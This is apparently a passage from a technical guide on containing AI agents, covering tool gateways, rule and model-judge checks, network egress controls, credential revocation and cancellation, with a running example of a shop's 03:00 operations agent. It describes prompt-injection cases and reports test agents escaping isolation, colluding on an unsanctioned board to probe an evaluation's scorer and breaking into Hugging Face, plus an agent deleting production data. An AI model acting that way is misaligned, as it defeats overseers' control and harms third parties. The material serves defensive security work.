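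Zhou and Zhang give a condition for avoiding this problem. Let E be all the effects that the gateway's checks could let through, and P the effects that the approved policy permits. The two usually use different vocabularies, because a policy may refer to "sending a summary to Alice" where the gateway handles a web request, so α translates the effects into the policy's terms. The gateway preserves the policy if:

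α(E) ⊆ P

The gateway must block anything that would have an effect outside the policy. Checking this requires knowing E, which nobody knows for a script with unknown contents.

They suggest effect contracts, which describe what each tool can read, change and send, and to whom. A contract for the shop's restart could state that restarting discards anything in memory, and the gateway could then refuse a restart while unsent confirmations are in memory. Contracts are difficult to keep accurate. The gateway misses any effect that a contract leaves out, and it blocks useful work if a contract lists effects that can't happen. A tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service may keep the same name and arguments, so its contract would be wrong without any visible change in the requests.

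Until such contracts exist, the shop can make its operations easier to understand. An engineer can review everything that "release order 4127" does, but to review "run this script" she must also fix which version of the script the gateway will run.

A gateway can also track earlier requests and block dangerous combinations, but this is hard to do precisely. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested two such methods. They blocked forbidden copies of sensitive data, but also wrongly blocked an unrelated note sent after a sensitive read and a copy to a private destination.

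### The aiAuthZ tests

Kodathala's aiAuthZ, from July 2026, is a gateway that puts unusual emphasis on identifying the user behind each request. Each user signs every message with a secret key, and each of the agent's tool calls must cite the latest signed message. The gateway then applies the permissions of the user who signed that message. An email that claims to come from the owner doesn't change whose permissions apply. The gateway runs on a separate machine, where the agent cannot read or change the policy.

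He tested it with eight attacks adapted from Agents of Chaos, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to misuse live agents. He ran each attack five times on each of 15 models, at different settings, and counted an attack as attempted if the model produced the dangerous call at least once. Among the 14 models with complete results, the share of attacks refused ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused half. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call got through.

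That last result is less impressive than it looks because the setup nearly guaranteed it. The gateway's policy reserved every dangerous tool for the owner, and the gateway treated the attacker as someone else. Kodathala acknowledges this and says the point is that the outcome no longer depends on the model. That claim seems fair, and useful for a company that changes models several times a year.

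He also compared aiAuthZ with two other designs on nine cases from the same study:

| Design | Cases blocked | Why it missed the others |
|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | 9 of 9 | None missed |
| Rules about arguments only, in the style of Open Agent Passport | 4 of 9 | The attacker used a tool that the owner may use, and the rules didn't distinguish between them |
| Delegation tokens only, in the style of the Agent Identity Protocol | 0 of 9 | The tokens contain no rules about arguments |

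Kodathala tested his own simplified versions of the other two designs rather than the original software. He describes the comparison as a test of which components matter, not a ranking. The zero is especially easy to misread because the protocol in *AIP* (2026) controls what one agent can delegate to another, and he notes that its designers expect users to pair it with a policy system.

He ran two models on 20 combinations of task and attack from the banking part of AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for malicious instructions. Neither model completed any attack even without a defence, so the gateway had little left to prevent. It still blocked seven calls aimed at the attacker's goals, including payments and password changes. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80% for both models.

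The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to decide, while a model call took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. The gateway's time covers only the decision, and a gateway on another machine also adds a network trip, but fixed checks are still clearly fast enough. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* measured whole workflows on an isolated MCP server and found that the controls added between 0.03 and about 8 milliseconds.

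These aiAuthZ results come from one author testing his own system. His tests also favour its main strength, because most cases involve one person impersonating another. The shop's agent has a different problem. If the monitoring system signs the alert as the user, any malicious delivery note the agent then reads takes effect with that user's permissions. Kodathala states that signed messages don't help here and only the limits on tools and arguments do.

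### Tests of other gateways

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, reports a public test of the original Open Agent Passport, with a $5,000 prize for getting an agent to break its rules. Attackers persuaded the model to do so 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, but none of 879 attempts succeeded under a restrictive one. Taken at face value, the results suggest that the policy mattered far more than having a gateway. However, Uchibeke works for the company behind the system, and different people may have attacked in the two conditions. The system took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, still a small fraction of the time a typical model call takes.

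*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used MCP gateways in their default configurations. The main experiments used 450 simulated tasks in customer management, finance and travel. Of these, 150 were ordinary, 150 included a malicious user request, and 150 had malicious text in a tool or in the data it returned. Four of the gateways give the agent the complete list of tools at the start, while the other three make it search for the tools it needs.

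With GPT-5.4, attacks hidden in tools or data succeeded 47.2% of the time on average through the complete-list gateways and 30.9% through the search gateways. Ordinary task success was similar, at 87.2% and 85.1%. Fewer attacks succeeded through the search gateways because the agent was less likely to come across a malicious tool description. The search gateways had no clear advantage when the malicious text was in the data, as it would be with the shop's delivery note.

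These figures come from a single run, and they concern how gateways present tools rather than how well they enforce a policy. A company that wrote strict rules might do much better, but one that installs a gateway and keeps the default settings should expect many attacks to get through.

The number of tools also affects token use and speed. When Zheng and colleagues added 1,500 irrelevant tools, the complete-list gateways used about 233,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per turn and took 64 seconds per task, while the search gateways used 12,600 tokens and took 39 seconds. With no extra tools, the complete-list gateways were faster, at 21 seconds against 30, so searching would waste time for an agent with two tools.

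### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

A gateway can decide whether to allow a request by applying fixed rules, which always give the same answer to the same request. It can also use a language model to judge whether the request is safe. The model might recognise a danger that no rule covers, but it is slower, costs money for each decision and can give different answers to the same request.

Two papers from the AgentTrust project, both titled *AgentTrust* (2026), tested its software, which checks agents' actions before they run. The May paper compared rules alone with rules followed by a judge that reviewed every action the rules hadn't blocked. The June paper let the judge intervene only when its confidence was high. Both papers used the project's own set of 630 actions.

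| Method | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone, May | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| Rules, then a judge on everything not blocked, May | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| Rules alone, June | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Rules, then a judge that acts only when confident, June | 0.9% | 2.1% |

The judge caught most of what the rules missed. In the May version it also more than doubled the false alarms, largely because it tended to flag actions when it lacked context, such as whether they affected a test environment. The rules took about 2 milliseconds per request and the judge about 1.6 seconds. That would add about five seconds to the shop's three requests, which hardly matters, but an agent making 600 requests one after another would wait about 16 minutes.

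The project developed its rules partly on these actions, so unfamiliar ones are a better test. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the AgentTrust rules and several model judges on 1,119 actions. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in the two familiar collections, but 52.9% in a third, which covered cloud accounts, databases and similar systems and is the most like the shop's production environment. In the June AgentTrust paper, on a set of attacks that depended mainly on meaning, rules classified 48.1% of the actions correctly, and four judges classified between 83.6% and 85.2% correctly.

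These rules look for text that matches a known danger, so they miss unfamiliar ones. A default-deny rule can instead block legitimate actions. The shop's gateway refuses everything except two operations, so it would refuse a new kind of repair as well as a new kind of attack, just as aiAuthZ refused the first payment to a new recipient. The 52.9% figure is therefore a strong argument against relying on lists of forbidden commands, but we can infer little from it about short lists of permitted ones.

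Yang mainly asked whether a second check helps. If two checks fail independently, the share of dangerous actions that both miss should be roughly the product of their miss rates. The rules missed 13.4% of dangerous actions and one judge missed 10.5%, so both should have missed about 1.4%, close to the actual 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% should both have missed 1.1%, but they both missed 5.2%, because models tend to make the same mistakes. A company that already has a judge would probably gain more from adding rules than from adding another model, even one from a different supplier.

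Nobody in Yang's tests was trying to get past the checks, but an attacker who can influence the text of a request can word it to get past the judge. Performance also varied greatly with the test material. On another team's collection of risky shell commands, the rules missed 77% and the judges missed between 60% and 73%, counting referrals to a person as misses.

A judge can also change without the company changing it. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, and an older model answered 50 of them. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field naming the model that replied. Versions can differ a lot. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of 560 dangerous actions and raised 4 false alarms on 379 harmless ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and raised 76 false alarms. Yang collected the two sets of answers under somewhat different conditions, so not all of the difference is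 due to the model. Still, a company that uses a judge should record which version made each decision and test the judge again whenever the version changes.

Some designs use a model only to write the rules, not to apply them. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a written policy into fixed rules once, which took 40 model calls in its airline test, and then decides each request in about 3 microseconds. People can review the rules before they take effect. This review is still necessary because, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out, a rule can give the same wrong answer every time.

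When a gateway uses both fixed rules and a model, the order in which it applies them matters. Tran and colleagues propose a classifier that sends clear cases to fixed rules and ambiguous ones to a model, but a misrouted request may get only the weaker check. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which concerns agents that revise themselves, lets a fixed check overrule a model's approval but never lets a model overrule a fixed refusal. This seems better for a production gateway, because an attacker who fools the model still can't do anything the rules forbid.

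The shop doesn't need a judge for an agent with two permitted operations. A judge becomes more useful as the agent's requests become harder to list in advance, as with free-form queries or shell commands. The judge's mistakes could also do the most damage on those requests.

### When the gateway fails

A gateway that brokers credentials for every production system is a better target than any single agent. In Kodathala's threat model, an intruder who controls the gateway defeats the whole design. In aiAuthZ, the intruder could even forge a user's approval, because the gateway holds a copy of the key each user signs messages with. Separate signing keys that never leave the user would prevent this forgery, but checks would be slower and managing keys would take more work.

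Attackers have already targeted gateway software. Kodathala relays a report that someone published backdoored versions of LiteLLM, one of the seven gateways that Zheng and colleagues tested, and that users downloaded them about 47,000 times in three hours. The download count doesn't show how many organisations ran those versions, but a company that installs gateway updates automatically could give an attacker its most valuable credentials.

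The shop can limit the damage by keeping the gateway's own permissions small. An administrator account would expose everything if the gateway's checks had any error. If the gateway's database account can read only three columns, an intruder at the gateway can read only those columns through that account. The vault should apply the same limit, or the intruder could request a more powerful credential. Running separate gateways for orders and payments would also help, though each one needs maintenance.

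Okta, which sells a combined platform for identity and privileged access, recommends that organisations use one platform for both. It says this keeps the records together and that removing an agent from the platform revokes its access. These are real advantages, but one compromised administrator could then create an agent, approve its access and connect it to production.

A gateway can also stop working. Open Agent Passport fails closed by default, refusing every request if the authorisation service is unavailable. Operators can make it fail open, allowing requests without a check, but Uchibeke intends this for development and migration. Failing closed is almost always right for production, because an attacker who crashed a gateway that fails open would remove all its limits.

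If the fault that stopped the confirmations at 03:00 has also stopped the gateway, failing closed prevents the agent from repairing either. The shop should run the gateway on systems that don't depend on the ones it protects, and keep a separate emergency login that engineers can use but agents can't.

Running several copies of the gateway makes an outage less likely, but the copies have to share their records. Kodathala warns that without a shared store, one copy would accept a repeat of a message that another had already accepted. The shop's limit on restarts needs a shared count for the same reason.

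## Blocking network routes that avoid the gateway

The shop's gateway can refuse a third restart only if the agent has to send the request through it. If the agent's machine can also connect directly to the cloud API, an agent with a working credential can restart whatever that credential permits, and the gateway won't log it. A gateway can therefore guarantee its limits only if every network route from the agent to the protected system passes through it.

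A route that avoids the gateway can be indirect. For example, the agent may have no connection to the orders database but be able to log in to a reporting server that has one. The shop can look for such routes by switching off the gateway on a staging copy of the network. If the agent can still reach the database, at least one route avoids the gateway.

Closing these routes also protects against credentials that nobody knows about. An agent that finds an old database password in a configuration file can use it only if the agent can connect to the database. Finding every stray password is hard, and a network rule works even for the ones nobody has found.

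### Default deny and segmentation

Under default deny, the network blocks every connection that a rule doesn't allow. Many company networks apply this to incoming traffic (ingress) but let machines inside connect to almost anything outside. For an agent, outgoing traffic (egress) is usually the greater concern, because its queries, commands and leaks all travel outwards. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes a coding assistant that reads a project's documentation, finds a planted instruction to download and run a program, and follows it. With default-deny egress, the model might still produce the command, but the download would fail.

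Segmentation divides a network into zones and limits the traffic between them. The shop could put the agent in one zone, the gateway in another and the production systems in a third. The agent's zone would allow outgoing connections only to the gateway and the model provider, and the production zone would reject all connections from the agent's zone. Both zones would then block a direct connection from the agent to production, so a mistake in one zone's rules wouldn't open the route.

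The shop can't put the cloud API in a zone because it is a public service on the internet, so the shop has to block that route at the agent's end. Some cloud providers also let a customer restrict a credential to particular source addresses, which would make the gateway's credential useless from the agent's machine.

Agent products often leave customers to block these routes themselves. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that only some agents had even basic network filtering in May 2026. It recommends applying the same egress rules to web browsing, APIs, messaging, email and shell commands. Otherwise, an agent whose browser is limited to permitted sites may be able to fetch a forbidden page from its shell.

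### Rules by name and by address

A firewall usually filters traffic by IP address, the number that identifies a machine on a network. This works well for the shop's gateway, which has a fixed internal address, but poorly for an outside model provider, whose addresses change and may also serve unrelated sites. With a rule based on a domain name, the enforcing system follows the agent's name lookups and allows connections to whatever addresses the permitted name currently has.

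Such a rule depends on those lookups returning trustworthy answers, but whoever controls the records for a permitted name could point it at the shop's own database. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) built a proxy for testing coding agents that rejects a permitted name if it leads to an internal address. It also rejects a connection if the server name in the encrypted handshake belongs to a different host.

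### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

In Boundary-Bench, Davidovich and colleagues ran the proxy on the agent's own machine. A firewall rule rejected any traffic from the agent's user account that avoided the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent had started. This works only while the account has no administrator rights on that machine, because an agent with those rights can rewrite the firewall's rules.

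Enforcing network policy outside the agent's environment removes this dependence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a company that trains open models, describes a separate component for each sandbox. The component processes the sandbox's network packets and opens new connections only for traffic that the policy allows. The same policy works with both kinds of sandbox Reflection uses, so the company can change how it isolates an agent without rewriting the policy.

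### A Kubernetes design for the 03:00 agent

Kubernetes is software that runs programs in containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. Its control interface, the API server, accepts commands to start, restart, resize or delete anything in the cluster. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, October 2026) describes an architecture for agents that operate such clusters. It assumes that an attacker who gets the agent to read a malicious instruction then controls every tool call the agent makes, so each restriction has to hold against a hostile agent.

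If the shop ran its services on Kubernetes, the design would give the agent these connections:

| Connection from the agent | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster's DNS service | Yes | The agent has to look up the names of the systems it may reach |
| The gateway | Yes | All queries and restarts go through it |
| One named host at the model provider | Yes | The model runs there |
| The Kubernetes API server | No | A tool server behind the gateway sends the restart |
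| The orders database | No | A tool server behind the gateway sends the query |
| The rest of the internet | No | The task doesn't need it |

To restart the confirmation service, the agent sends a request to the gateway, which checks it and passes it to a tool server. The tool server has its own identity and a narrow set of permissions, and it sends the command to the API server. (The design also has an engineer approve restarts in production.)

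A direct route to the API server would let the agent bypass the gateway, and the server's ordinary permissions can't check whether the alert is still open. Some permissions that look routine, such as those for running commands inside other containers or issuing tokens, also lead to much wider access. Blocking the route prevents the agent from using a cluster token directly, even if it finds one.

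The design adds a check at the API server in case the network rule fails. The paper's example policy stops agents from deleting workloads, reducing them to zero copies or changing the cluster's control systems, even if an agent reaches the API server with a stolen token. However, it applies only to identities in the agents' part of the cluster. The shop's restart request would use the tool server's identity, so the shop would have to extend the policy to tool servers, in line with the paper's list of components.

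The example network policy also lets the agent look up any domain name. These lookups can carry small amounts of data to servers outside the company. The shop could prevent this by allowing lookups only for the names on its list.

Tool servers need their own egress limits. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a third-party tool server whose description is changed months after approval to tell the agent to include a secret in its requests. If the agent complied, a default-deny egress policy on the tool server would stop it from forwarding the secret to an arbitrary outside host. Code that the agent writes and runs has the tightest limits and runs in a separate sandbox, normally with no external egress.

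The big cloud providers' Kubernetes services don't support name rules equally well:

- Google's service supports them but caps each name at 50 addresses.
- Microsoft charges extra for them and notes that performance may suffer above roughly 1,000 requests a second for each pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers.
- Amazon's built-in network rules don't support names, so a customer has to install other software or force traffic through a proxy.

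On all three, if the cloud provider hosts the model, a private connection to it lets the rule use a private address instead of a public one.

### What people have tested

Podala Narasimha reports no measurements. The claim that every threat meets at least two layers of defence is the author's assessment, and the paper describes its four attack examples without running them. It proposes a useful experiment, switching off the upper layers to see whether the next layer prevents the harm on its own, but leaves it to future work.

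*KedgeFlow* (2026) tested direct connections around its own gateway and found that the routes it tried were restricted. The paper acknowledges that the tests don't show that the operating system would keep the credential from an agent, because the test program already knew it, and that they don't cover every program that can change the target. Blocking other routes also doesn't correct a bad policy. With a deliberately permissive policy, a harmful command obtained valid permission through the gateway and took effect.

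Houlamy and colleagues ran 360 attacks on their grading system, and none of the completed attempts succeeded through a flaw in its design. These results provide little evidence about the network controls, because the attacking model had instructions not to attack the proxy or the underlying machine. The team reviewed the proxy's code separately.

An organisation can learn more about its own network by testing it before each run. Davidovich and colleagues ran three kinds of probe before starting an agent. The first attempted each forbidden operation directly, the second tried to get around the restrictions, and the third confirmed that permitted operations still worked. If the system couldn't enforce a restriction, the agent didn't run.

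Before the shop's agent starts at 03:00, a small program inside its environment tests the network routes, which might take a few seconds. The program tries to connect to the orders database, the API server and an unrelated website, and all three attempts should fail. It then tries the gateway, which should answer. If any result is wrong, the agent doesn't start and the system wakes an engineer. The shop should repeat the test while the agent runs, because a rule could change at 03:05, after the first test has passed. Even when repeated, the test covers only the routes that somebody thought to include.

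### An allowed domain opens the whole service

A destination rule controls only where the agent connects. Houlamy and colleagues point out that allowing a domain gives access to everything the service offers. A task usually needs only a few of those operations, but a stronger sandbox won't block the rest because the policy itself allows them.

The agent at PocketOS sent its deletion request to Railway's API. If the agent needed that API for its work on the test environment, an egress rule that permitted this work would also have allowed the deletion, because both use the same service. Allowing an agent to reach a code-hosting site for downloads creates a similar problem, because the site may also accept uploads and the agent could send customer records there.

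Almost every agent has to reach a model provider, whose API may offer more than the model. Houlamy and colleagues note that it can include web search and file storage, where one run could leave data for another. The provider's servers carry out the search, so that traffic never crosses the customer's network and the customer's egress rules don't apply to it. Houlamy and colleagues' system therefore puts a relay between the agent and the provider. By default, the relay forwards only requests to the model, and it adds the provider's credential itself.

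The relay can't prevent all leaks, because whatever the agent reads becomes part of the model's input. If the agent reads a customer's address, the address goes to the model provider in normal operation. Podala Narasimha treats this as a remaining risk that organisations must manage by contract and by limiting what the agent can read.

### Inspecting individual requests

More detailed rules can narrow the gap. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training AI agents, describes an egress proxy whose rules cover the host, the path (the part of a web address after the host name) and the type of request, such as reading or submitting. The proxy refuses any request that no rule allows. The team needed this precision because software registries can contain the solution to a training task. For one group of tasks, the team allowed Python packages and model downloads but not datasets. For others, it blocked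 every path that led to the task's own code.

A proxy can't see the path of an encrypted request unless it decrypts the traffic. It usually does so like this:

1. When the agent's program opens a connection, the proxy answers in place of the real service, with a certificate that the organisation's own certificate authority has signed.
2. The program accepts the certificate because the organisation has told the agent's machine to trust that authority.
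3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks it against the rules.
4. If the rules allow the request, the proxy sends it to the real service over a second encrypted connection.

TLS inspection takes work to set up. Reflection had to install its certificate authority in several places because different programs keep separate lists of trusted authorities. Programs with strict certificate pinning, which accept only a particular certificate or authority, don't work with inspection at all. Tokens tied to the agent's TLS certificate also fail, because the proxy makes the connection to the service.

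Inspection also gives attackers a new target. The proxy sees every password and customer record in the traffic, and an intruder who steals the certificate authority's private key could impersonate almost any website to the agent. An organisation may reasonably inspect traffic to the two or three services where inspection matters and block all other traffic.

Sometimes the agent doesn't need outside access. Reflection can redirect requests for software packages to internal copies, which the company chooses and controls. The shop could likewise keep a copy of the confirmation service's manual on its own network. Podala Narasimha concedes that one drawback of default deny is that it breaks tools that fetch documentation, and a local copy would avoid this.

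The list of permitted requests is easier to write with evidence of what the agent uses. The *Avalon-M1* proxy has an audit mode that logs the requests a policy would refuse but lets them through. The shop could run its agent in audit mode on a staging copy for a week, review the log and then switch on enforcement. When the proxy refuses a request, it returns the reason immediately, so the agent's tools don't hang.

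### The case for enforcing rules in the network

Tran and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, argued in August 2026 that the network is the natural place to enforce security rules for agents. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A language model's behaviour is hard to predict, and text that an agent reads can manipulate it.
2. Defences inside the agent, such as warnings in its prompt or extra training, depend on the same model, so they can't provide guarantees.
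3. Under the end-to-end argument, a classic principle of network design, a function belongs at the endpoints of a connection when only they can perform it correctly and completely. Here the endpoint is the agent, and a manipulated agent can't reliably block its own leaks.
4. A control outside the agent can observe everything it sends, provided that all its traffic passes through that control.
5. Network engineers already have suitable methods, such as central policies that many devices enforce, and permissions that a sender must obtain before it can transmit.
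6. Rules for agents therefore belong in the network.

The case against relying on the model is strong, and the results of Uchibeke's prize contest support it. The claim about endpoints is the weak point, because a connection has two of them. The agent doesn't control the orders database at the other end, which can refuse to return a customer's address more reliably than any device in between. The argument shows that enforcement belongs outside the agent, but not that it has to be in the network. Enforcing rules in the network has a clearer advantage when the agent connects to outside services, because the shop can't change how those services check requests.

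Another objection is that network controls can't check whether a permitted exchange is appropriate. Suppose the shop allows its agent to send delivery addresses to a courier. If the agent sends the customers' complete order histories as well, the connection looks much the same. Tran and colleagues accept that connection rules alone can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved service but not from sharing too much with an approved one.

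The proposal draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits its context. For example, medical details may be appropriate in a health application but not in a message to a restaurant booking service. A program running alongside each agent would check every message's sender and recipient, whom the information concerns, what kind it is, and the terms on which the sender is sharing it.

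This is a proposal, and the team reports no tests of it. Someone would have to label the shop's data before the program could apply such rules. Tran and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate the context the agent supplies, and that nobody can control what an outside service does with data after receiving it. A program that reads every message in this way is a gateway, and ordinary network rules serve the simpler purpose of preventing the agent from bypassing it.

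### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it acted to contain them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal its answers.

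The network isolation around the tests failed, and Houlamy and colleagues conclude that rules restricting only destinations would not have prevented it.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation, which partly measured their skill at breaking into systems. The case shows that isolation can fail even at a company with considerable expertise, but it doesn't show how often isolation fails around deployed agents. An agent that counts orders and restarts one service has far less reason to probe its surroundings, though a malicious instruction could lead it to do so.

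OpenAI later paused part of its latest models' reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

An organisation that relies on isolation may not notice promptly when it fails. OpenAI identified its agents as the probable attackers a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim made it public. The shop should therefore send an alert whenever its agent's environment attempts a connection that the rules don't allow, whether or not the network blocks it. It should also collect records of these attempts outside that environment, where the agent can't alter them.

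## Ending sessions and withdrawing access

An alert about a forbidden connection attempt is useful only if the organization can cut off its agent's access. "Termination" can mean at least five different events, each of which leaves something running.

### Five ways for access to end

| Event | What triggers it | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle timeout | No activity for a set period | The quiet session and usually its connection | Anything the agent started elsewhere. The agent can also log in again if its credential still works |
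| Maximum session length | The clock, however busy the session is | That session | The same, unless a new login needs a new decision |
| Token expiry | The time written into the token | New requests that carry the token | Connections the token opened earlier, work that a system has already accepted, and the agent's ability to fetch another token |
| Revocation | Someone's decision to withdraw a credential | New requests, at each system that has learned of the decision | Requests at systems that haven't, and anything done with a different credential |
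| Stopping the process | Someone ends the agent's program | The loop that calls the model | Remote queries, queued jobs, agents running elsewhere, and use of the credential by anyone with a copy |

Open connections survive more changes to access than people expect. A database typically checks a password only when a client logs in, so changing the agent's password leaves its existing connection working.

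A queued job usually runs under the identity of the program that processes the queue, and that program does not check the agent's token. Any other agents that the agent delegated work to may have their own tokens.

None of the five events deletes data that the agent has already copied. Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can outlast access to its source. In its comment on NIST's post, Atsign claims that its product can revoke data after delivery. That may work for data that stays inside Atsign's software, but nobody can take back a customer's address once it has gone to a model provider.

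New credentials are the most dangerous thing an agent can leave behind. If the agent has used the cloud API to create a key, revoking the agent's token normally leaves that key working, because the cloud provider treats it as a separate credential. The shop can withdraw the key only if it knows the key exists.

### Idle timers and session limits

An idle timer, such as those under AC-12, never disconnects an agent that keeps polling, but it can disconnect one that is still working. Suppose an agent asks a shop's PostgreSQL database to total five years of sales, which takes 25 minutes. The agent sends nothing while it waits, so a gateway with a 15-minute timer closes the connection. By default, PostgreSQL doesn't check during a long query whether the client is still connected, so the query keeps running. The agent reconnects and asks again, and two copies of the query now slow down the shop.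 Keep-alive messages would prevent the disconnection, but they would also stop the timer from ever closing the session. It is better for the agent to submit long work as a job with an identifier, so that it can disconnect and collect the result later.

NIST limits both session length and idle time for people in SP 800-63B, the part of its digital identity guidelines that covers login. Under the 2025 revision, a session at the middle level of assurance should last no more than 24 hours and end after at most an hour of inactivity. At the highest level, 12 hours is a firm maximum and the recommended idle limit is 15 minutes. These limits suit an employee who logs in once a shift, but an agent making two calls a second could make 86,400 calls in a 12-hour session.

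The shop should base the agent's time limit on its task. For example, the authorization server could issue a five-minute token and renew it only while the alert is open. NIST warns in its post that organisations often deploy short-lived agents without realising that their credentials should be short-lived too. If an agent with a one-hour token finishes in four minutes, the token still works for another 56 minutes. Binding the token to a key doesn't help here, because the agent has the key.

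### How a revocation reaches the systems that enforce it

RFC 7009, OAuth's standard for token revocation, lets a program ask the authorization server to revoke a token. If the token is a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens, the server should also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same grant.

Many tokens are self-contained, so the system receiving the agent's requests can verify a token's signature and read its expiry time without contacting the authorization server. This is fast and keeps working when the authorization server is down, but the system will also keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

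Token introspection, defined in RFC 7662, lets a receiving system check with the authorization server whether a token is still active. This adds a network request to every call, and the receiving system needs a rule for what to do if no reply comes. Many systems therefore cache the reply. A 30-second cache avoids most of the extra requests, but the system may accept a revoked token for up to 30 seconds.

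The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework works the other way round, with the identity system announcing changes as they happen. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the announcements, including one for a revoked session. At the shop, it would work like this:

1. The gateway registers in advance to receive events about the operations agent.
2. An engineer withdraws the agent's access in the identity system.
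3. The identity system sends the gateway a signed message that identifies the agent and reports that its session is over. The gateway can also collect such messages by polling.
4. The gateway verifies the signature, finds the agent's sessions and closes them.

The standards cover the message and its delivery, but they don't guarantee how quickly it will arrive. The gateway's owner still has to program the gateway to act on the message.

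According to Microsoft's documentation, its continuous access evaluation responds in near real time, but delays can reach 15 minutes while events spread through its systems. Microsoft also lets participating programs hold tokens for up to 28 hours, because it relies on events to end access early. That is reasonable as long as the events arrive, but if one is lost, a token that would otherwise have expired within about an hour could keep working for more than a day.

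*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) is NIST's draft guidance on token misuse, IR 8587, for federal agencies and cloud providers. NIST published it in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. Both agencies and providers are involved in revocation, because the customer decides to withdraw access but the provider's systems have to refuse the token. According to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*, NIST warned in the draft that weaknesses in how organisations protect, validate and revoke tokens remain a serious risk.

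### What a delay costs

The number of operations an agent can still carry out after someone decides to stop it is:

operations after the decision = request rate × revocation delay

| What sets the delay | Longest delay | Agent at two calls a second | Person at one command every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-hour token that nobody can revoke | 1 hour | 7,200 | 120 |
| An event that takes 15 minutes to arrive | 15 minutes | 1,800 | 30 |
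| A five-minute token that nobody can revoke | 5 minutes | 600 | 10 |
| Introspection with a 30-second cache | 30 seconds | 60 | 1 |
| A gateway that learns of the decision within two seconds | 2 seconds | 4 | At most 1 |

These are worst cases. If the decision to withdraw access comes at a random point in a one-hour token's life, half an hour remains on average, and an agent making two calls a second could make 3,600 calls in that time. Ten copies of the agent working at the same rate could make 72,000 calls in a full hour. These totals exclude any calls made before someone notices a problem.

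The shop can also use the formula to choose its controls. If it can tolerate 20 more calls, the delay must be no more than ten seconds, and only the gateway in the last row is fast enough. Slowing the agent helps as much as revoking its access sooner. With a limit of one call every five seconds, an agent with a five-minute token could make 60 calls instead of 600.

But the formula treats all calls as equally harmful. Counting stuck orders another 600 times would do little except load the database, whereas at PocketOS the first call deleted everything. Revoking access faster reduces the number of later calls, but it can't reduce the harm done by the first.

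### Connections that are already open

A gateway that checks every request can enforce a revocation on the next request. A network proxy or a database may check only when a connection opens, so revoking access also requires closing any connections that are already open.

When a sandbox's policy changes, the proxy in *Avalon-M1* closes every connection opened under the old policy, including any still waiting for a reply from outside, and checks each new request against the new rules. The command that changes the policy returns only once those connections are closed and the new policy is in force, so its return confirms to the calling program that the old access has ended.

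*Avalon-M1* gives no timings for this, and its proxy serves training sandboxes, where a broken download matters little. Closing a connection doesn't cancel a request the proxy has already forwarded, so the outside service may still carry it out.

The shop can do the same for its database. It should first block the agent's login and then close the open connections. If it closed the connections first, the agent could reconnect before its login was blocked.

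### Stop buttons in agent software

An operator who cancels an agent would reasonably expect it to make no more changes once the software confirms the cancellation. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether this holds in six widely used frameworks for building agents. The test programs contained no model, so the results don't depend on how any model behaves.

In every framework, at least one configuration let a tool's action take effect after the framework reported the cancellation. In the Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread. Three of them stopped the same action cleanly when Khan wrote it as asynchronous code, which gives the framework regular chances to interrupt it. The JavaScript framework let the action take effect after cancellation even with asynchronous code.

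Timeouts varied more. Some frameworks reported a timeout, but the action still took effect. One made the caller wait past the deadline until the action finished, and another didn't let developers set a timeout on a tool it couldn't interrupt. That last design seems the most transparent, because the developer learns about the problem before the agent is in production.

*Airlock* (2026) also finds that stopping work in progress mostly depends on the running program complying with a request, and that only killing its process forces it to stop. A2A, a protocol through which agents pass tasks to each other, can cancel one task at a time, though "success is not guaranteed", according to its specification. It has no command to cancel all tasks. CrewAI has no cancel command, only limits on running time and iterations.

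A tool can be easier to stop if it checks in regularly. Khan also tested Temporal, an engine for long-running workflows. A task that regularly reported to the engine received the cancellation and changed nothing, while an otherwise identical task that didn't report still made its change.

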